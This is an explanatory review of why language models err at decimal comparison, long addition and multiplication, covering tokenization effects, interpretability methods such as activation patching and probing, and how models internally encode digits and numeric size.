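# Numeric comparison and arithmetic in language models: why they fail and whether knowing the circuit helps to repair them

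## Background: how a language model answers a numeric question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one piece at a time. Training on very large bodies of writing gives it some ability to compare numbers and calculate, although nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into it. This ability is uneven. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports near-human scores on competition mathematics alongside errors in fraction arithmetic, long addition and simple comparisons of size. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what a network computes, study these small tasks because each question has one right answer and the inputs are easy to vary. Some have used their findings to correct the errors, but it is less clear whether the corrections worked because of those findings.

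"Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" is a convenient question to follow through a model. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked it of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion adjustable weights. The model answered wrongly in some prompt formats and correctly in another.

### Splitting the question into tokens

A tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the network, cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, digits or groups of digits. The network receives these tokens instead of the characters themselves. Developers choose how the tokenizer splits numbers before training begins, and their choices differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen among the families that give every digit its own token. Newer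 Llama versions and OpenAI's open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

Llama-3.1 therefore splits 9.11 into three tokens ("9", ".", "11") and 9.8 into three ("9", ".", "8"). Only the last tokens differ, and 11 is larger than 8 even though 9.11 is smaller than 9.8. A Qwen model splits 9.11 into four tokens ("9", ".", "1", "1"), so the first difference is between 1 and 8, which matches the order of the decimals.

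A tokenizer that splits longer numbers into groups of three digits can count from the left or from the right. *Benford's Curse* (2025) illustrates the multi-digit scheme with 2718281.828459045, which is grouped from the left into 271, 828, 1, the point, 828, 459 and 045. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups from the right, so that the hundreds, tens and units of a long whole number always share one token and the three digits before them, which count thousands, share another.

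| Scheme | 9.11 | 1234567 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 9 / . / 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 9 / . / 11 | 123 / 456 / 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 9 / . / 11 | 1 / 234 / 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

Increasing a number by one can change how many tokens it takes up. Going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama 3, according to the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026).

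The way digits are grouped into tokens affects accuracy. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from March 2023 on additions such as 8302080 + 3529456. Grouped from the left, the first number ends in a one-digit token (830, 208, 0) while the answer ends in a two-digit one (118, 315, 36), so the groups do not line up. Commas force grouping from the right, as in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536. Adding them raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well as commas, but separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, which rules out familiar punctuation as the explanation. Nearly all of the loss came from sums whose answer was longer than either number added, where accuracy under left-hand grouping fell to 8.25%.

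### From tokens to an answer

The model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every component of the model reads from it and adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at position *i* in layer *l* as

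*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *f*(*i*, *l*)

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the combined output of the attention heads in that layer, and *f* the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the current position. Because a head can't read later positions, the model has no access to the second number at the token 8 in "9.8 or 9.11", so the comparison can't begin before the token 11. The model produces its answer from the last position of the prompt, which starts with no information about either number, so heads have to move that information there.

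An MLP uses only the vector at one position. It multiplies that vector by a learned matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a non-linear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the product back to the vector. It can therefore compute something about two numbers only if attention heads have already gathered information about both at that position.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the token 8 has a logit of 13 and the token 11 has a logit of 12, softmax makes 8 about 2.7 times as likely as 11 (*e* to the power 1). A system that always picks the top token writes 8 whether its logit is higher by 1 or by 0.01.

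The first token of an answer may not show which number the model will give. Sandoval used the "logit lens", which applies that last matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see which token ranks highest at each one. At layer 25, in the prompt format that led to the correct answer, the token 9 had become the top candidate, with a probability of 22.2% in the paper's text and 58.5% in its figure. In a format that failed, its probability was 0.3%. But 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with 9, so a high probability for that token means only that a number is coming. The model chooses between the two numbers two tokens later, after the decimal point, where the candidates are 8 and 11. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, avoid this problem by asking questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", so that the first token, Yes or No, gives the whole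 answer.

### Answering at once and writing out the working

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it yields one token. The system appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. How much of an answer the model must compute in one pass therefore depends on the tokenizer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) illustrates this with the sum 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens must compute the whole answer, 578, in one pass, while Gemma 2 9B, which writes single digits, needs only the 5 in the first pass. That first pass may still have to account for the other digits, since the leading 6 in the answer to 347 + 253 depends on a carry that starts in the units.

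Written working, or chain of thought, spreads the task over many more passes. A model that first writes "9.8 is 9.80, and 80 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths" has put its intermediate results in the text, where attention heads can read them in every later pass. Extra tokens alone do not have this effect. When Singh and Strouse padded their left-grouped sums with spaces, GPT-3.5 had more tokens to process, but its accuracy did not recover to the level it reached with commas. A model may therefore fail a comparison when it answers immediately but pass when it writes out the steps, so an analysis of one case may not apply to the other.

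### Tools for looking inside

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for one task. Most evidence for circuits comes from intervening on a running model.

Activation patching replaces the output of a component in one run with its output from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs: one on a clean prompt ("Is 1987 > 1923?", answer Yes), one on a corrupt prompt ("Is 1923 > 1987?", answer No), and one on the corrupt prompt with a single component's output restored from the clean run. The measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of Yes minus the logit of No, and the normalised effect of the patch is

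effect = (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and −1 after the patch, the effect is 3/8, or 0.375. Because the clean and corrupt differences are equal and opposite in this example, any effect below 0.5 leaves the answer at No. Bhardia and colleagues measured an effect of 0.37 for the most influential head in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.20 for the next. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to plain probability because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

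In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that the direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting only one has no effect, so that head appears uninvolved. They also stress that the results hold only for the kind of prompts tested, so a circuit found using four-digit comparisons doesn't establish how the model compares decimals.

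Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) replaced the outputs of the heads they ranked most important in LLaMA2-7B with averages taken over sentences that contained no calculation. Accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. On the group's own arithmetic sentences, ablating heads in random order changed accuracy by no more than about 2%. This comparison helps to interpret the fall, because any damage to the model might have lowered its score.

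A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a model's vectors. For example, one could record the vectors at the token 347 and several hundred other numbers, train a probe to predict the tens digit from them, and test it on numbers it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the digit is recoverable from the vector, but it takes an intervention to determine whether the model uses it.

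Steering is one such intervention. It adds a chosen vector to the activations, or rescales them, while the model runs. Bhardia and colleagues added multiples of the direction along which a head's output varied most, and found that the margin between Yes and No shifted roughly in proportion, often far enough to reverse the answer. For example, adding 2 to a margin of −1 gives +1, which changes the answer from No to Yes. The same shift reverses a correct No as well as a wrong one, so being able to change an answer is not enough to correct the model's mistakes.

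A single neuron or activation vector usually mixes many things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned directions, or features, which tend to be easier to interpret. Sandoval used one on Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 features, of which 50 are active at a time. Researchers label the features afterwards, often by having another language model read the texts on which each feature is active. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one in the base version of this model under the automatic label "references to biblical texts and verses", a kind of text in which 9:11 comes after 9:8. The label is a guess from examples, and finding out what the feature does requires patching or steering.

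### Reliability, and what would count as a repair

Average accuracy is the share of single questions that a model gets right. Reliability for longer work is the chance that a whole run of operations contains no error. If a model gets each operation right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets 100 operations in a row right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% accuracy, the probability is about 90%. Ni calls this a "weakest link" problem because one wrong intermediate number spoils an otherwise flawless deduction.

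If errors cluster in a few kinds of input, assuming they are independent overstates the failure rate for most runs and understates it for runs made up of those inputs, which may fail nearly every time. An average score of 99% can hide this, which is one reason to look for the cause of a class of errors even when the overall score is high.

A repair, accordingly, is a change that removes a class of errors on unseen inputs without harming other behaviour. To credit it to the discovery of a circuit takes more than that, and four tests are useful:

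1. The change works on numbers and prompts that played no part in finding or fitting it. An adjustment tuned on 9.8 and 9.11 in one wording may do nothing for 7.6 and 7.13 in another.
2. It spares other abilities, including neighbouring ones. Software version 9.11 does come after version 9.8, and a model should still be able to say so.
3. It beats ordinary fine-tuning, that is, further training of the model's weights on examples of the task, with the same data.
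4. It beats the same change made to an equal number of randomly chosen components.

A repair method could work on unseen inputs, preserve other abilities and be useful even if knowing the circuit contributed nothing to its success. Comparisons with fine-tuning and with random components help test whether it did. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial example. After they trained only 32 selected heads of LLaMA2-7B, accuracy on the school word problems of GSM8K rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, compared with 24.6% when they trained every weight. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 46%, whereas full training cut it to 40.5%. They also varied the number of heads from 8 to 64, but always took them from the top of their ranking, so we don't know whether 32 heads drawn at random would have done as well.

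## Which comparisons and calculations go wrong

Numeric errors cluster in a few kinds of question, which vary with the model and with whether it writes out its working. Some small open models from 2024, whose internals researchers can study, get short decimal comparisons wrong. The largest models of 2025 and 2026 make most of their measured errors in long calculations.

### Comparing numbers

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight large models on nine numeric tasks, with 500 problems each. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10^−14 to 10^15. Because current models almost never fail to compare two random numbers, the group asked for the largest or smallest in a list of two to five and added lists of numbers that share their leading digits. Accuracy on this task ranged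 from 95.8% to 100% across thirteen combinations of model and reasoning setting. Qwen3 235B had the lowest score, 95.8%, with reasoning off, and reached 100% with reasoning on.

Some models made more errors on a related task. Kreitner and colleagues listed several intervals, labelled with letters, and asked which one contained a given number. Without reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick chose the right letter 76.0% of the time and DeepSeek v3.1 81.4%, although both had found the largest or smallest number in more than 99% of lists. The two tasks need the same pairwise comparisons, so the extra errors may come from turning the result into a letter.

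How close the two values are also matters. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini answered more than 92% correctly for pairs written in two different notations, and made errors especially when the values were close. In the standard decimal example, 9.8 is only about 8% larger than 9.11, so errors could come from the closeness of the values as well as the difference in length. Asking about 9.80 and 9.11 removes the difference in length without changing the values.

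In the same experiments, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always picked the second number regardless of the values, superficially imitating the one solved example in the prompt. A model that always picks the second number scores 50% on a balanced test. It also gets "9.11 or 9.8" right and "9.8 or 9.11" wrong, so it could score 100% or 0% on a decimal test that uses only one order.

Reversing the question is another useful check. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes prompts that ask for either the larger or the smaller quantity, with the two quantities placed before or after the question. A model that consistently ranks 9.11 above 9.8 should answer 9.8 when asked for the smaller number, whereas one that is merely biased towards the token 11 would answer 9.11 both times.

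### Explanations for the decimal error

The ranking of 9.8 and 9.11 depends on what kind of label they are:

| Reading | 9.8 | 9.11 | Larger or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | 9 and 80 hundredths | 9 and 11 hundredths | 9.8 |
| Software version | eighth update to version 9 | eleventh update to version 9 | 9.11 |
| Date, month first | 8 September | 11 September | 9.11 |
| Date, day first | 9 August | 9 November | 9.11 |

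Bible references follow the same order as version numbers. A model trained on ordinary text has seen all of these conventions, so it might apply the wrong one. It might instead have learned a faulty rule for decimals that treats the digits after the point as a whole number, so that 11 counts as larger than 8. A third possible explanation is that the tokenizer causes the error by presenting 11 as a single unit.

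All three explanations predict the same wrong answer for this pair, and testing other pairs only partly distinguishes them. The numbers 245.8 and 245.11 can't be dates, and no book of the Bible has 245 chapters, so a model that still chose 245.11 as the larger would not be confusing them with dates or Bible verses. Confusion with version numbers is harder to rule out, because comparing versions means comparing the parts after the point as whole numbers. The version and faulty-rule explanations therefore describe the same calculation but differ over why the model performs it. Adding a unit, as in 9.8 metres and 9.11 metres, should help a model that mistakes the numbers for versions, but not one with a faulty rule for decimals.

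The clearest example of the faulty rule is in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), which quotes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model wrote that the whole-number parts match, compared .11 with .8, and concluded that 9.11 is larger because 11 is greater than 8. It didn't mention versions or dates. It chose the first number offered, so a habit of picking the second can't explain the answer. The transcript shows that a model can make the error even when it writes out its working. But this is a single transcript, which the paper uses to promote a model trained to call tools, and it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

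The evidence that dates or Bible verses interfere is less direct. It rests largely on automatically generated labels for internal features, such as the biblical feature in Neuronpedia.

Ni attributes the error to tokenization, arguing that a model asked about 9.11 and 9.9 wrongly compares the final tokens, 11 and 9. But this doesn't seem to be the whole cause. In Sandoval's tests, Llama-3.1-8B compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in others, although the tokenizer splits the numbers the same way each time, so the token 11 isn't enough to produce the error. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, because the model in the transcript still treated the two 1s as eleven even though, according to Dutulescu and colleagues, Qwen's tokenizer separates them.

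Ni also describes tokenizers that merge digits according to how often they occur together, so that 12345 might be one token and 12346 two. Singh and Strouse found this irregularity in GPT-3, whose vocabulary contains some three-digit numbers and lacks others. Irregular merging can't explain decimal errors in models that group digits by a fixed rule, such as Llama-3.1. Only the narrower claim about the token 11 could apply to those models.

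In Ni's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 90% accuracy on decimal comparison at much greater lengths than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. Ni attributes this to their tokenizers, but the three models also differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. Researchers also disagree about how some models tokenize numbers. Kreitner and colleagues class every model they tested except the two Geminis as using multi-digit or subword tokens, which contradicts Dutulescu and colleagues on Qwen.

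Kreitner and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training small models, with 117 million weights, from scratch on the same tasks with different ways of encoding numbers. Accuracy at finding the largest or smallest number was 99.1% both with a subword tokenizer, which can put several digits in one token, and with one token per digit. For multiplication, accuracy was 29.0% with the subword tokenizer and 78.4% with one token per digit. Multi-digit tokens evidently don't stop a model from learning to compare numbers when it is trained on millions of examples. They might still make mistakes more likely in a model that has learned about decimals mainly from ordinary text, where such examples are rarer.

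A proper test of the tokenization claim would change the tokens but not the digits, as Singh and Strouse did for addition by inserting separators. Rewriting 9.8 as 9.80 would not test the claim, because it makes the final tokens 80 and 11 and also lets the faulty whole-number rule give the right answer.

The most likely explanation on current evidence is that these models sometimes treat decimals by a rule that works for whole numbers and version numbers. The prompt affects whether they do this, and a token such as 11 may make it more likely.

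### Adding long numbers

Tokenization has a clearer effect on addition. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 added less accurately when digits were grouped into tokens from the left. With this grouping, when the sum was longer than either of the numbers added, the first three digits of the answer were always right, but the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token, was nearly always wrong. The wrong digit could be off by almost any amount, so a missed carry doesn't explain the error.

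The few errors on other sums were instead mostly off by one. This was true of 24 of the 25 mistakes when digits were grouped from the right, and of 53 of the 56 mistakes when they were grouped from the left and the answer had no more digits than the numbers being added. Nearly all of them fell on the last digit of a token. That digit depends on whether the next group, which the model has not yet written, produces a carry.

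Models from 2025 have similar difficulty with longer sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven model configurations 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. None of the several other prompts the group tried raised accuracy significantly, so wording seems to matter less here than for Sandoval's comparison.

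Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place left gives 5555550 + 123456, or 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which a random answer would do only about 0.002% of the time.

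The other kind is a close-carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In 347 + 251 = 598, the tens column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 6. In 347 + 261 = 608, the tens column adds up to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts with 5.

Together, the two kinds of error made up 92.4% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those from GPT-5. These percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so they don't measure how often it was wrong. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while misalignment was more common in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

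Close carries help to explain why models make more mistakes on longer sums. In a random sum, about one column in five is a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has about four and a 75-digit sum about fifteen. If the errors are independent, a model that gets each close carry wrong 2% of the time has a 92% chance of getting all four right and a 74% chance of getting all fifteen right. Bie and colleagues tested this idea on sums with exactly fifteen close carries, counting how many each model got right before its first mistake. The counts often followed the predicted distribution closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry than independence implies.

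Singh and Strouse, by contrast, found no relation between accuracy and the total number of carries. The two results are compatible because the total mixes easy carries with hard ones. A column containing 8 and 9 always produces a carry, but a column containing 4 and 5 produces one only if another carry comes in from the right. Singh and Strouse also used numbers of seven to nine digits, so each sum would contain only one or two close carries on average.

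Misalignment errors are more closely tied to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so one or two are left over at the end unless the number's length is a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues found that it was more accurate at those multiples, so a slightly longer sum could be easier than a shorter one. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same cycle. Gemini and Gemma, which appear to use single-digit tokens, had no such cycle but tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model line numbers up, and that leftover tokens of a different length undo part of the benefit.

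Carries are harder to anticipate when a model adds more than two numbers. Each column passes on either 0 or 1 when there are two numbers, but anything from 0 to *k* − 1 when there are *k*. A model that writes the leading digit first has to determine the carry into it before writing any of the later columns. Bie and colleagues cite work by Baeumel and colleagues (2025), who studied sums of several three-digit numbers in smaller models and attributed close-carry errors to a failure to anticipate carries that run through more than one column. The large models that Kreitner and colleagues tested also did worse at averaging a list than at adding or subtracting two numbers. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting scored 33.2% on averaging and 76.6% on adding or subtracting. An average also requires a division, so the gap can't be due only to the number of operands.

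### Multiplication and division

Long multiplication takes far more steps than addition. Adding two 15-digit numbers takes 15 column sums, while multiplying them by the school method takes 225 single-digit products, plus the additions that combine them. The exact-answer scores that Kreitner and colleagues measured clearly show the difference. Each cell in the table gives a model's percentage with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, followed by its percentage with extended reasoning.

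| Model | Largest or smallest in a list | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 / 100 | 76.6 / 98.4 | 14.2 / 97.8 | 6.6 / 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 | 82.2 / 91.0 | 20.6 / 42.2 | 21.8 / 48.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 74.6 / 92.4 | 20.2 / 63.6 | 16.4 / 54.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.8 / 100 | 64.4 / 92.0 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 15.6 / 47.0 |

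The prompts forbade calculators and code, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the commercial models used them anyway. Kreitner and colleagues therefore treat those scores as upper limits. Even so, GPT-5 with extended reasoning got only 46.8% of powers and roots and 34.4% of standard deviations exactly right.

Wrong answers are often close to the correct ones. Kreitner and colleagues also used a score that measures approximately what fraction of an answer's 15 significant digits is correct before the first error. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting averaged 30.9% for multiplication, equivalent to the first four or five digits. For addition and subtraction it averaged 93.7%, even though nearly a quarter of its answers were wrong. A model can therefore look much more dependable on a benchmark that gives credit for being close than on one that requires the exact number.

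### Models tested in 2026

Multiplying short numbers without written working is no longer difficult for at least one recent model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% on products of four-digit numbers, apparently with no visible working. The difference from GPT-5's earlier score of 14.2% is not a measure of progress, because many of the numbers in that earlier test were much longer.

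Ni's tests cover a wider range of tasks and include Number Cookbook, a benchmark that combines basic operations such as comparison, addition and digit extraction with four ways of writing numbers: integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Ni divides the problems into shorter and longer groups. The share that GPT-5.4 got exactly right fell from 76.6% on the shorter problems to 40.2% on the longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 82.2% to 50.0%.

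Ni varied the amount of reasoning only for Gemini 3. At the minimal setting, the model scored 92.5% on the shorter problems and 63.4% on the longer ones. At the high setting, it scored 86.4% and 85.0%. Extended reasoning almost closed the gap in accuracy between shorter and longer problems but slightly lowered accuracy on the shorter ones.

These figures need some caution. Ni describes the longer problems as lying outside the range the models saw in training, but the companies don't publish that range. On a separate set of school word problems, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the standard version and 85.5% on a version with an extra clause, which ought to be harder, so the scoring may partly reflect how a model formats its answers. The survey's reference list also contains a note to verify who wrote one of its benchmarks. The fall in accuracy with length matches what Bie and colleagues found,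 but the exact percentages are less certain.

None of these evaluations gives a separate error rate for pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, so we can't assume that the newest models fail the way Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B do. The newest models could still sometimes make the decimal error despite the near-perfect comparison scores of 2025.

The most recent figures for calculation with room for long written working come from *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which compared ten language models with Mohsenvand's own arithmetic system. The test had 220 problems, twenty at each length, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. On the 40 problems at those two lengths,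 the error rate was 7.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32.5% for Gemini 4 Argon.

This reverses the usual ranking of addition and multiplication, but the sums were also far longer than the products. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, while a 1,000-digit sum has 1,000 columns that the model must keep aligned. Twenty correct products out of twenty at one length are also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

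Five weaker open models solved between 149 and 199 problems, and mostly ran out of tokens on the long sums and products. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 problems when it answered directly and only 3 when it wrote out its working. Running out of tokens is easy to notice, but the three errors from GPT-6.1 Sol were complete answers, well within the token limit and in the same form as its correct ones, so a user could find them only by checking the sum.

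## How models encode the size of a number

To choose between 9.8 and 9.11, a model needs some internal record of each number. Some researchers have recovered a number's separate decimal digits from a model's vectors, while others have recovered its overall size, on a logarithmic scale, along a single direction. These findings seem to conflict because the two codes should produce different errors. An error in one digit might turn 833 into 633, while slight noise in the record of size would turn it into 831 or 834.

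### Separate digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model had stored noisy quantities, most of its errors would have been small.

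The model's comparison errors also had little to do with how close the two numbers were. Levy and Geva tested it on pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It chose wrongly for 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model encoded size noisily, it should have made the most errors on the units pairs and the fewest on the hundreds pairs.

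To look for the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained circular probes. These treat the ten digits as points on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that 9 is next to 0. The target point for digit *d* is

(cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10))

Each digit position has its own probe, which multiplies the model's vector by a learned two-row matrix. The result is a point in the plane, and the angle of that point gives the digit. For 375, the angles should be 108 degrees for the 3, 252 for the 7 and 180 for the 5.

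The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on 200 others. Averaged over layers 3 and above, they got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Similar probes for digits in other bases mostly scored 20% or less. These serve as a control, because a probe that could compute digits the model doesn't represent should have succeeded in base 7 too. The result for Mistral is unsurprising, since its tokenizer separates the digits. But Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so it must have learned from text which digits a number such as 375 contains.

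Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses this code. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the sign of both circle coordinates for one digit. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry. Editing the tens digit of 375, for example, should produce 325. The model wrote the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and units. It came within roughly one step of the intended digit in about half of cases. A similar edit along a linear direction for size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

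The digits therefore have some causal influence, but most edits did not have the intended effect, even though Levy and Geva amplified the edited component by a factor of 19. They accept that the model may also encode the number in other ways, or that some information may have moved to later positions before layer 3. They also suggest that storing digits separately would protect a number from small errors. A 1% error turns a stored quantity of 120 into about 121, but is too small to change any separately stored digit.

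### One direction for size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used a simpler probe, which predicts the base-2 logarithm of a number *x*:

log₂ *x* ≈ *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the model's vector at the last digit of the number, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction, and each step of a given size along it multiplies the predicted number by the same factor. In two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B, the predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms from the first layer onwards.

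This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the test numbers were spread evenly over lengths from 2 to 10 digits, and on such data length alone accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm. The first-layer probe in LLaMA-2-7B captured little more than length, giving similar predictions for all numbers with the same number of digits. The probes predicted the real numbers better than random numbers of the same length, so the vectors contain more than length. But the probe did not come within 1% of the true value for even half of the numbers at any layer. For 5,678, an error of 1% is about 57, far too large for exact addition.

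A probe fitted to logarithms also doesn't show that the model spaces numbers logarithmically. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) instead used principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using the numbers' values. Along this direction, Mistral-7B placed successive powers of ten at nearly equal steps, as a logarithmic scale would. LLaMA-2-7B compressed large numbers more than that, and Llama-3.2-1B compressed them less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction put numbers only loosely in order, with a rank correlation of 0.41, although a probe trained on the values found a direction with a correlation of 0.93.

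Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, logarithmic spacing fitted these distances better than even spacing at every layer in the later half of the network. Differences in logarithmic size explained 55–63% of the variation in distance, while differences in the number of digits explained 8–15%, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. But Cacioli didn't separate size from the identity of the digits, so the vectors could still encode the digits themselves.

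### Comparing numbers in different notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, by Yuchi, Du and Eisner, tests whether models can use the information in their vectors. Its questions mix two notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The model has to recognise that the first number is 570, because matching up the written digits doesn't help. Each model saw one solved example and then answered 1,600 questions about numbers with 2 to 9 digits.

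Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 50–70% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 94.19%. Yet linear probes on the open models' hidden states picked the larger number with 93.5–98.9% accuracy. The table gives these percentages and the results of a later training experiment.

| Model | Stated answers | Linear probe | Stated answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Stated answers after fine-tuning with a probe loss |
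|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |
| Average | 57.33 | 96.44 | 91.61 | 94.83 |

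The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the probes learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the models had a single example and no training. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in that example, Llama-2-7B switched all its answers to the other position, so its score is a poor measure of what it can work out. Giving up to five examples helped every model, but the open models still stayed near chance when the two values were within about 7% of each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75–85% of those pairs right.

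Yuchi and colleagues trained probes for three different quantities, which for 570 and 580 work as follows:

- The magnitude probe reads the vector at the end of each number and predicts its base-2 logarithm. The correct values are 9.155 and 9.180, and comparing the two predictions gives an answer.
- The log-ratio probe reads the vector at the end of the whole question and predicts log₂(*a*/*b*), where *a* is the first number and *b* the second. The correct value is −0.025, and the minus sign means that the second number is larger.
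- The classification probe reads the same vector but predicts only which number is larger. This is the probe in the table.

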